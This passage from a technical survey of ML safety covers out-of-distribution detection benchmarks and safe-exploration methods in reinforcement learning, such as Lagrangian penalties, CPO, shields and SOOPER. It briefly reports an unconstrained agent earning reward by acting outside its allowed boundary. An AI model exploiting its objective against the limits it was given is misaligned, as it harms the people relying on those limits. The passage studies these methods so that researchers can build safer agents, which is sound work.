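| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

They chose λ to have a negligible effect on accuracy. They ran no control with the same further training but no outliers, although ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce changes this large. With an FPR95 of 9.5%, even the improved CIFAR-10 detector would raise far more false alarms than real ones if anomalies were rare. A system that withheld its answer at each alarm would also fail to answer nearly a tenth of ordinary inputs, though its measured accuracy would be unchanged.

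Developers could generate outliers instead of collecting them. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting other anomalies. They also tested an earlier method that trains a generator to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers improved these to 97.2% and 11.8%. A later method, VOS, generates artificial feature vectors instead of images.

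PixMix takes a different approach and doesn't label anything as an outlier. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, collected about 14,000 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures that strongly activate particular parts of a network. For each training image, the method goes through these steps:

1. Half the time, apply a standard change such as a rotation.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, from none to four.
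3. In each round, add or multiply in either a fractal or feature visualisation or a freshly altered copy of the original image.
4. Train the classifier to give the mixed image its original label.

On ImageNet, PixMix raised AUROC from 79.7% to 85.7% and accuracy from 76.1% to 77.4%, so it has a small capabilities externality. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 77.7% with ordinary training to 89.3%, nearly matching the 90.3% from Outlier Exposure.

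The gains from all these training methods look smaller in the OpenOOD comparison, which includes harder anomalies. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the near and far percentages are again AUROC.

| Training and score | CIFAR-100 near / far | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-200 near / far | ImageNet-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 80.3% / 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 86.4% |
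| Ordinary, energy | 80.9% / 79.8% | 77.3% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 88.3% / 81.4% | 76.8% | 84.8% / 89.0% | 85.8% |
| VOS | 80.9% / 81.3% | 77.2% | 82.5% / 91.0% | 86.2% |
| PixMix, softmax | not tested | not tested | 82.2% / 90.2% | 85.8% |

Outlier Exposure improves detection of near anomalies on CIFAR-100 by eight points and lowers accuracy by about half a point. On ImageNet-200, it improves detection of near anomalies by 1.5 points but worsens detection of far ones by about one point. VOS does barely better than the energy score on an ordinary classifier. On the full ImageNet, PixMix improved near detection by only 0.8 points and far detection by 0.4, although its accuracy matched the original study's 77.4%. The original study's tests included random noise and computer-generated blobs, so its six-point gain probably depended in part on easy or unnatural anomalies.

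The best near result on the full ImageNet, an AUROC of 82.2%, came from combining AugMix with ASH. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, and ASH is a score that prunes and rescales activations. ASH alone scored 78.2%, so adding AugMix gained four points, but it also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. Most of the other training methods lowered accuracy by less than a point. UDG lowered it from 86.4% to 68.1% on ImageNet-200 and also made detection worse.

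### The evidence that accuracy drives detection

Vaze and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress in detecting unknown classes could come from better ordinary classification. They trained a small network with three methods, the softmax baseline and two versions of a specialised method called ARPL. The network learned some of the classes in each dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and had to recognise images of the rest as unknown. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones. This correlation covers different datasets as well as methods, so some of it probably arises because handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both tasks.

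A second test avoids this problem by using only ImageNet classifiers. The researchers chose 1,000 unknown classes that were close in meaning to the ImageNet classes and 1,000 that were distant. Across several network designs, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with detection of the close classes and at 0.63 with detection of the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. At least within that family, a developer who switched to a more accurate network would also get a better detector.

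In their third experiment, they trained the softmax baseline for longer, with stronger image alterations and label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. They also tested the largest logit as a score instead of the largest probability.

| Method, AUROC | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, as earlier work reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% |
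| Better-trained baseline, softmax | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Better-trained baseline, largest logit | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| Specialised ARPL method, as published | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Specialised ARPL method, better trained | 93.9% | 82.5% |

The plain classifier with the largest-logit score beat the previous best results by an average of 0.7 points across six benchmarks. When the specialised method also used the improved training, the average difference was only 0.03 points. Earlier papers often hadn't reported accuracy, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement in detection came from a better classifier. This is the argument for the 2022 proposal to report both accuracy and detection performance.

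It is less clear that accuracy itself caused the improvement. Longer training and stronger image alterations can change a network's features in ways that both raise accuracy and directly help detection. Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why accuracy itself would help. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and a well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. But calibration describes inputs like the training data, so a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on dogs can still be confident about a horse.

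They also compared only methods that use no extra outlier data, which excludes Outlier Exposure. Their results are therefore consistent with Outlier Exposure's eight-point gain on near CIFAR-100 anomalies, which came with a slight drop in accuracy.

### Methods above and below the accuracy trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 plot of accuracy against anomaly detection shows the trend among ordinary classifiers and marks methods in two positions. One, which they label a capabilities method, moves a model along the trend, so it detects anomalies about as well as other classifiers with the same accuracy. The other is above the trend, where a model detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict.

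The PixMix study gives a similar comparison with numbers for ImageNet classifiers that have the same design and differ only in how their training images were altered.

| Training images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 77.3% | 72.2% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 77.4% | 81.7% |
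| AugMix | 77.2% | 84.2% |
| AutoAugment (searches for the most useful alterations) | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| SIN (adds copies in the style of paintings) | 74.6% | 84.8% |

Six of the methods raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but their effects on detection ranged from a 7.5-point loss in AUROC to a 6.0-point gain. SIN lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and improved detection by 5.1. Cutout is a useful control for PixMix because it reached the same accuracy, but its AUROC was 4.0 points lower. This comparison suggests that at most two points of PixMix's six-point gain in detection can be attributed to its higher accuracy.

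The choice of pictures for PixMix also affects accuracy and detection differently. On CIFAR-100, mixing in 300,000 random photographs instead of fractals and feature visualisations gave slightly better accuracy (80.4% against 79.7%) but worse detection (86.2% against 89.3%). These results all use the easier anomalies in that study, so the size of the gains may not carry over, but they show that two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect anomalies.

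### Where the accuracy trend stops

Studies with many models have since found that accuracy predicts anomaly detection well mainly among weaker classifiers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested pretrained classifiers on anomalies of graded difficulty. At most difficulty levels, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.73 with detection, higher than any other factor they examined. Among the most accurate fifth of models, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. These models span a narrower range of accuracy, which would lower the correlation by itself, so the drop doesn't prove that the relationship changed. However, in the same group, detection correlated more strongly with how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (0.54–0.77, up from 0.4–0.5).

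*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the softmax score. Among models with low or moderate ImageNet accuracy, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. From about 75% accuracy, AUROC varied much more, and the pretraining data mattered more.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the most controlled of these studies. It tested 21 detectors on eight sets of anomalies, using 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet with different methods. None of the classifiers had training aimed at detection. Among classifiers less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the rest, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08, and across all 56 it was 0.04.

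Most of the less accurate models had been through adversarial training, so the rising part of the trend may reflect that method more than accuracy in general. The models that gave up the most accuracy for robustness also tended to be worse at detecting anomalies, which suggests that these two safety goals conflict. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline among the most accurate models to methods such as Mixup and CutMix. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so anomalies and ordinary images overlap more.

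The trend also depends on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for ordinary images that the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong:

| Score | Anomalies against correctly labelled images | Anomalies against wrongly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those from the training data. The softmax score confuses anomalies with ordinary images that the classifier finds difficult. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, it splits exactly into two parts. If a share a of ordinary images gets the right label, then

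AUROC = a × AUROC for correct images + (1 − a) × AUROC for incorrect images.

With the softmax figures and 76% accuracy, this gives 0.76 × 90.7 + 0.24 × 67.7, or 85.2%. If accuracy rose to 86%, AUROC would rise to 87.5% even if the classifier got no better at telling anomalies from correctly classified or misclassified images. Each point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points of AUROC in this way for softmax, 0.05 for the nearest-neighbour score, and almost nothing for GRAM. Part of the link between accuracy and detection is therefore a property of the score, as it was for the Brier score in the comparison of calibration metrics.

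The formula also implies that a classifier that made no errors on ordinary images would reach a softmax AUROC of only about 90.7% if the other figures stayed the same. This agrees with the judgement in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that perfect accuracy would leave anomaly detection far from solved. The formula can't explain the whole pattern, because both parts of the AUROC rose and then fell as accuracy increased.

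Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of anomaly and 21% to the pairing of detector and training method. Activation clipping and similar scores worked best on the original ResNet-50, where their designers probably developed them, and often did much worse on classifiers trained with newer methods. Measuring a detector's differential safety gain therefore requires a trend fitted with the same detector and kind of anomaly. Researchers proposing a new score should also test it on several differently trained classifiers.

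GRAM's results differ between the two studies. It had the second-best average rank across the 56 models, but in the OpenOOD comparison it scored only 61.7% on near ImageNet anomalies, 14 points below softmax. Krumpl and colleagues included simulated sensor failures and very different images, such as handwritten digits. This may explain some of the gap. The studies may also have used different settings.

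### When the anomalies are not new

A detection result can be too high because the supposedly unknown classes were in the training data. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training included classes that also appeared in the test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues explain that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification, because the model had already seen labelled examples of what it had to flag. They removed the overlapping classes in version 1.5.

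Removing shared classes still leaves similar images. The outliers for CIFAR-100 and one of the two near test sets both came from ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's strong result on the near test sets to this similarity. The original Outlier Exposure study removed every CIFAR image from its web photographs, but not other photographs of the same kinds of object.

Some results do show that a classifier can learn from unrelated outliers. One trained on house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, got better at detecting emojis. The variety of outliers seems to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. It was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30. Increasing the number to 50 added only another 0.2 points.

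Pretraining can leak classes in the same way. In Vaze and colleagues' comparison, a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted, but its pretraining data had included some of those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a sharp rise in AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. The anomalies came from the larger ImageNet collection, which developers often use for pretraining. Such a result would lie above the trend in an accuracy plot and look like a large differential safety gain, though the model may only be recognising images familiar from pretraining.

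Results for large pretrained models are hard to interpret because the pretraining data may have included the classes treated as anomalies. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier at classification and at every kind of detection they tested. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, was better on far anomalies but not clearly better on near ones. Two vision transformers trained in the ordinary way were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but no better at detection. Broad pretraining may therefore help detection more than accuracy does, but without knowing what was in the pretraining data, we can't tell whether the models generalised or had already seen the anomalous classes.

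Some older studies also inflated their results by choosing their detectors' settings on the test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues chose settings on separate anomalies, drawn from different classes than those in the test. They also excluded two popular sets of resized images, because a detector could identify these from obvious visual artefacts rather than from the objects shown.

A detector can also look better than it is because the ordinary images are too clean. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the ordinary images, near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than ten points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax score. They count an alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog as a mistake, since dogs are a known class. That may be too strict for safety, because the classifier labelled only 54% of this mixed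 set correctly, and a warning that it is likely to be wrong would often be useful. Whether these alarms count as errors depends on whether the operator wants to find new kinds of object or unreliable answers.

### Anomaly detection in text

The Outlier Exposure study also tested text classifiers, using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier that sorts posts into 20 discussion groups, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for one that judges film reviews. The classifiers were small recurrent networks from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

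The same study tested models that predict the data itself rather than classes. An input's anomaly score can then be how improbable it is under the model. For text, this is the negative log-probability of a passage divided by its length. A model that predicts ordinary data better does not necessarily assign lower probability to anomalies. An image model trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC was 15.8%, much worse than guessing. Outlier Exposure raised this to 75.8%.

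For a language model that predicted whole words, Outlier Exposure raised average AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2%. The training pushed the model towards giving every next word the same probability whenever it read Wikipedia text. That is harmless for a model that only has to handle one collection of newspaper text, but it would severely reduce the capability of a general-purpose model, which has to read Wikipedia. Measuring capability only on the newspaper text would not reveal this loss.

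General-purpose language models also lack a fixed list of classes, and their training text covers so many subjects that it is hard to say which prompts are anomalous. Probes that screen prompts for harmful content avoid this difficulty because their developers specify the content in advance, but they therefore detect known dangers rather than unfamiliar inputs. A developer could instead collect normal traffic to define ordinary use, then apply a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score to the model's activations. This would leave the model's capability unchanged, but the image results suggest it would need testing on near anomalies and on each new model.

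## Limiting harm while a reinforcement learning agent explores

A reinforcement learning agent has to enter unfamiliar situations to improve at its task, whereas an anomaly detector can flag an unfamiliar input and leave the decision to someone else. Some of the situations the agent enters will be harmful. Safe exploration methods try to keep this harm below a limit throughout learning, which is harder than producing an agent that behaves safely once training is over.

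### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. For a delivery robot, the reward might be 1 for each parcel delivered and the cost 1 for each collision. The agent searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

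maximise E[ r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … ]

subject to E[ c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … ] ≤ d.

E is the average over many episodes, γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit. The first sum is the agent's return and the second is its cost. Because the limit is separate from the reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth.

The limit applies only to the average cost per episode. A policy could meet a limit of 25 by incurring no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the hundredth. If a single failure is unacceptable, the designer has to limit the cost of every step or forbid certain states.

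### Final cost, violations during learning, and return

The cost of the final policy measures how safely the agent behaves after training. Return is a proxy for capability, much as reward in Atari games is in Hendrycks and Mazeika's work. Neither measures safe exploration. The household robot that dropped forty plates while learning could still have a final cost of zero.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, therefore also report

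cumulative violation = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d,

where C(t) is the policy's cost after t training steps. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost in four equal stages of training is 65, 45, 25 and 15. The overshoots are 40, 20, 0 and 0, which average 15, so the cumulative violation is 15/25, or 0.6. The final policy is safe, and a table of final results would not show the earlier overshoots.

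This measure excludes harm within the limit. An agent that incurred a cost of exactly 25 in every episode would have a cumulative violation of zero. With 1,000-step episodes, it would still accumulate 12.5 million units of cost over 500 million steps, the length of Tomilin and colleagues' training runs. That is harmless in a simulator, but the total also matters when training a physical robot.

Return can also mislead as a measure of capability, because an unconstrained agent may earn some of it by doing what the limit forbids. In one CRAX task, a sphere has to circle a point while staying inside a boundary. In the filmed episode at the hardest level, the unconstrained agent circled outside the boundary the whole time. An agent that does the task properly has to give up the reward earned there.

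### Penalties whose weight changes during training

The simplest safety method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. If the multiple is too small, the agent ignores the limit, and if it is too large, the agent may do almost nothing. A Lagrangian method adjusts the multiple, written λ, as training goes on:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost C.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small step size.
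3. Improve the policy, using reward − λ × cost in place of the reward.
4. Return to the first step.

Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the cost limit is 25. The policy's cost is 65, so λ rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.9. The agent becomes more careful and its cost falls to 15, so λ drops to 0.9 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.8.

A shortcut that earns 2 units of reward and incurs 3 units of cost was worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 at the original weight, so the agent had a reason to take it. The shortcut is worth −0.7 after the first update and −0.4 after the second. But if the agent's cost stays at 15, two more updates lower λ to 0.6, and the shortcut becomes worth taking again, at 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. The policy can therefore alternate between exceeding the limit and staying within it.

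The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so violations are part of how the method learns. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note that classical methods of this kind guarantee safety only eventually or on average. A refinement called PID control adjusts the weight based on the current overshoot and how fast the cost is changing, as well as the sum of past overshoots, so the weight reacts sooner and swings less.

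### Checking each policy update

Before each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) uses data collected with the current policy to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. It picks the change with the largest estimated gain in return among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit. If the current policy is already over the limit, CPO reduces the cost first.

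For example, if the current policy has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, CPO would reject an update predicted to add 6 to return and 8 to cost, but accept one predicted to add 4 to each. It also requires the new policy to stay close to the old one, because the data come from the old policy and the predictions get worse as the two diverge.

CPO's guarantee therefore depends on small updates and accurate estimates, and even in theory the policy can slightly exceed the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that methods that keep every update within the limit often neglect how the agent should explore to gather the most informative data.

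### Fast learning and frequent violations in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safety methods and an unconstrained algorithm, PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. They trained each method ten times per task and level, with a cost limit of 25. The table counts results over the 24 combinations of task and level.

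| Method | How it handles cost | Final policy within the limit | Best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian penalty | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian penalty with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much of its budget remains | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 17 | 8 |
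| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when under the limit, cost when over it | 14 | 3 |

PPOLag was the most reliably safe, but it had the best return in only two combinations. Ordinary training with PPO stayed within the limit in only three combinations, none at the hardest level.

For four of the methods, the researchers also measured learning efficiency and cumulative violation during training on the easiest level. They define learning efficiency as the average return over all of training, divided by the best final return that any of the safety methods reached on that task. P3O had the highest mean efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the most cumulative violation, or tied for the most, on seven of the eight tasks, all except Point Circle. No method exceeded the limit on two of those seven, so P3O was strictly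 the worst on at most five.

In another task, a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit, yet all four methods finished within it. FOCOPS was the only one that never exceeded the limit during training, but it barely learned the task, and its robot hardly moved enough to break the speed limit. Cumulative violation should therefore be read alongside return.

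PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either violated it. The two had similar mean efficiency and their final results on this level were close, so comparing their final policies would miss most of the benefit of PID control.

### A survival-based method on Safety Gymnasium

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat a violation as a chance that the episode has ended. A step with violation c multiplies the current reward and everything after it by

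α = exp(−λc),

where λ sets how harsh the method is. With λ = 0.2, a violation of 1 makes α about 0.82, so the agent loses 18% of its reward from that step on. A violation of 5 makes α about 0.37. Violations early in an episode do more damage because more reward is still to come.

Two versions, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, were tested on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, an older and widely used set of simulated robot tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. Both had substantially lower cost than an unconstrained algorithm and kept a competitive return. VT-MPO was generally more cautious, while AS-SAC could earn more reward but had results that varied more between training runs.

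Two tasks were harder. On PointGoal, where a robot steers to a series of goals around hazards, neither version met the limit after one million training steps. After three million, AS-SAC had an average cost of 23.3, with a spread of 11.4. An average so close to the limit of 25, with so large a spread, suggests that some training runs still exceeded it. On CarButton, a variant of AS-SAC with a fixed λ either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, depending on the setting. None of these settings produced a safe and useful policy for CarButton, though one may still exist.

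Some failures occur because policies with the same average survival can have very different average costs. Suppose λ is 0.1. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has a survival score of exp(−1), or about 37%. A policy with a cost of zero in 37% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest has almost the same survival score, but its average cost is about 630. Only the first policy is within the limit. Milosevic and colleagues show that the two measures agree when violations follow one particular distribution, and they use departures from it to predict where the method may fail.

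Milosevic and colleagues compared policies after a given amount of training, so their comparison doesn't show how much harm the agents did during that training. Their method also only discourages unsafe actions. Where an agent must never take such actions, they recommend using mechanisms such as shields alongside the method or in place of it.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield sits between the agent and its environment. It checks whether the system could still avoid harm after each action the agent proposes. If not, the shield substitutes a safe action, and the agent learns from the result.

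Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 2.5 metres away and can brake at 1 metre per second per second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. The agent proposes to keep going for another half-second, which would leave only 1.5 metres, too little room to stop. The shield brakes instead, and the robot stops half a metre from the wall.

This protection works from the first step of training, as long as the shield's model is right. If a wet floor halved the braking force and the model didn't account for it, the robot would need 4 metres to stop and would hit the wall. The shield also needs a safe action to substitute at every point, so it has to intervene while one is still available.

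A shielded agent may never learn to avoid danger itself, because the shield blocks dangerous actions for it. If someone removes the shield after training, the agent's policy could be unsafe. A very strict shield also blocks many harmless actions, which lowers the agent's return. These false alarms reduce capability in the same way as a language model's refusals of harmless requests.

### Safe areas that grow with evidence

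A shield needs to know in advance what is dangerous. Methods based on certified safe sets start with a small area known to be safe and extend it as measurements come in. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a Mars rover on a grid. The rover knows how its moves will change its position but not how steep each cell is. Their rule lets it treat a new cell s as safe if there is a cell s′ in the safe area with

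lower bound on safety at s′ − L × distance from s′ to s ≥ h.

Here h is the safety threshold, and L is the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance. The rover must also be able to reach the new cell from the safe area and return, because it could get stuck in a cell that is itself safe, such as one at the bottom of a pit.

On the Mars map, safety is minus the tangent of the slope, so the threshold of 29 degrees corresponds to h = −0.554. L is 0.08, which means safety is assumed to change by at most 0.08 per unit of distance. Suppose one cell's safety is, with high confidence, at least −0.35, a slope of about 19 degrees. A cell one unit away then has a safety of at least −0.43, and one two units away at least −0.51, so both are above the threshold. At three units the bound is −0.59, which is below the threshold, so the rover has to take measurements closer to that cell before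 it can treat it as safe.

The rover estimates each cell's safety by averaging noisy measurements from the cells around it. With the paper's formula and settings for 1,600 cells, the margin of error is about 0.146 with ten nearby measurements and 0.101 with a hundred. More measurements can't reduce it below 0.08, because neighbouring cells may really differ by that much.

Murali and colleagues prove that, at their settings, the rover has at least a 95% chance of never entering an unsafe cell. The proof assumes that the starting area is safe, that the rover's moves have known effects and that L is correct. The last assumption may fail at crater edges. If safety dropped by 0.3 between two adjacent cells, the rover in the example could drive onto a slope of about 33 degrees.

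They compared their method with an older one, SNO-MDP, using terrain data from a camera in orbit around Mars and randomly generated rewards.

| Result | New method | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |

The count of 1,979 can't be right for the map the paper describes. A 40-by-40 grid has 1,600 cells, and the paper reports that one-sixth of them are unsafe, which leaves about 1,333 safe cells. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its claim that the new method certifies nearly three times as many safe states is unreliable until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment.

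If the reward figures are correct, the new method is better on both safety and return. Its return is probably higher because a rover with more ground certified as safe can reach more valuable places. But the two methods differed by only one safety violation. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops expanding the safe area once the best-looking route lies inside it, which could account for part of the gap between the methods. On an artificial 20 by 20 grid, neither method had a violation and both found similar rewards.

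The new method uses less computation, but it expands the safe area more cautiously and so needs more exploration steps. This suits a rover with a weak processor and plenty of time, but may not suit a machine that wears down with every step.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues assume that the agent begins with a policy that is safe but not very good, which they call a policy prior. It could come from a simulator or from old data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent try something better and hands control to the cautious policy before the cost can exceed the limit. At each step it checks whether

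cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost < d.

The estimate is for taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain.

Suppose costs are not discounted, the limit is 25, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 12. It proposes a shortcut between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 6 and adds a penalty of 9 for uncertainty. The total is 27, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes nearby, the model's predictions are less uncertain and the penalty drops to 3. This brings the total down to 21, so the agent may try the shortcut.

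The agent practices mostly inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. Whenever the cautious policy would take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a conservative estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. The agent therefore has an incentive to find routes that earn more than the cautious policy would, without triggering the handover. A bonus for uncertain areas encourages it to collect data that improves the model.

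Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the average shortfall in return, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero. The main assumptions are:

- the cautious policy really is safe under every version of the world that the agent considers possible at the start;
- the model's stated uncertainty is large enough to cover its errors;
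- the world changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast, and random disturbances follow a normal distribution.

Practical implementations estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which can all be wrong in the same way. The theorem therefore supports the general design more than it guarantees the safety of any particular robot.

On five tasks where the cautious policy came from an inaccurate simulator, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. Its return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. SOOPER was also used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the return rose to roughly twice that of the cautious policy, and the car met the safety constraint throughout.

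### What the agent has to know at the start

SOOPER requires a safe policy to start from, and the rover a safe starting location. Some prior knowledge of this kind is hard to avoid, because an agent with no information about costs can't tell whether its first action is harmful. Li and colleagues work out how much knowledge is enough in problems with a finite number of states and actions.

If the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below the limit and also knows that policy's costs, the algorithm can keep every policy it tries within the limit, with high probability. If the agent knows the policy but not its costs, it can first estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it has to search for a safe policy and may violate the limit along the way, but the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training continues.

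Staying safe slows learning, because the agent can collect data only with policies it has already classified as safe. The gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many episodes.

All these methods also assume that the agent can observe costs. But the safety rules are often unwritten, like the habits of a good driver. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead uses recordings of experts doing the task safely. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to resemble those the experts visited, which is a form of anomaly detection. In unfamiliar states, the method penalises the agent and discourages it from expecting more reward than in the nearest state the experts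 visited. But the agent still learns partly by acting, so it may enter dangerous states before it learns to avoid them. The classifier may also treat a safe route as dangerous because no expert took it.

### Whether safer exploration costs return

With penalty methods, limiting harm usually lowers the agent's return. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than relaxing it to 35 increased it. However, the loss can be small. In one navigation episode they show, CRPO avoided most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while unconstrained PPO drove through them and reached 33.

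Poor settings cause some of the apparent loss of return from safety constraints. PPO has a parameter, not specific to safety, that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS. Someone comparing the methods at default settings would have attributed the lower returns to the safety constraints.

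Results also vary widely between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues ran each method up to 20 times and calculated 95% intervals for final reward and cost. The interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with ten runs. A study that reports "no loss of return" from three runs may therefore be unable to rule out a loss of one third.

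Better models of the world can improve safety and return together. As SOOPER's model becomes more certain, the cautious policy takes over less often, so return rises under the same cost limit. Progress in computer vision would probably also help with both. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead of direct measurements, return fell and the cost limit became harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including PPO with no cost limit.

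A more capable starting policy doesn't always help. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on the hardest level with ordinary PPO before applying a safety method. On a task where a robot arm reaches around hazards, every method except FOCOPS ended up over the cost limit. On a walking task, the same approach let agents make better use of the cost they were allowed.

Whether SOOPER improves safety without raising capability depends on what it is compared with. The race car's cautious starting policy was already safe, and SOOPER doubled its return while staying within the same safety limit. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, this is a large rise in capability. Compared with an agent that starts from the same policy and learns without safeguards, SOOPER commits fewer safety violations during learning. On the simulated tasks, it did this without earning less return than the other methods that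 stayed within the limit.

A company with a physical robot may care most about whether it can train the robot in the real world at all, which neither comparison measures. Without a safe method, it might have to keep using the cautious policy. Safe exploration could then raise capability by making more practice possible, even if the method reduces return per hour of practice. That could also lead to wider use. Many current methods still need too much practice to be used on a physical robot. A single robot would need 87 days without a break to take 500 million steps at 0.015 seconds each, the step length CRAX uses for its two-legged robot.

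### Agents built on language models

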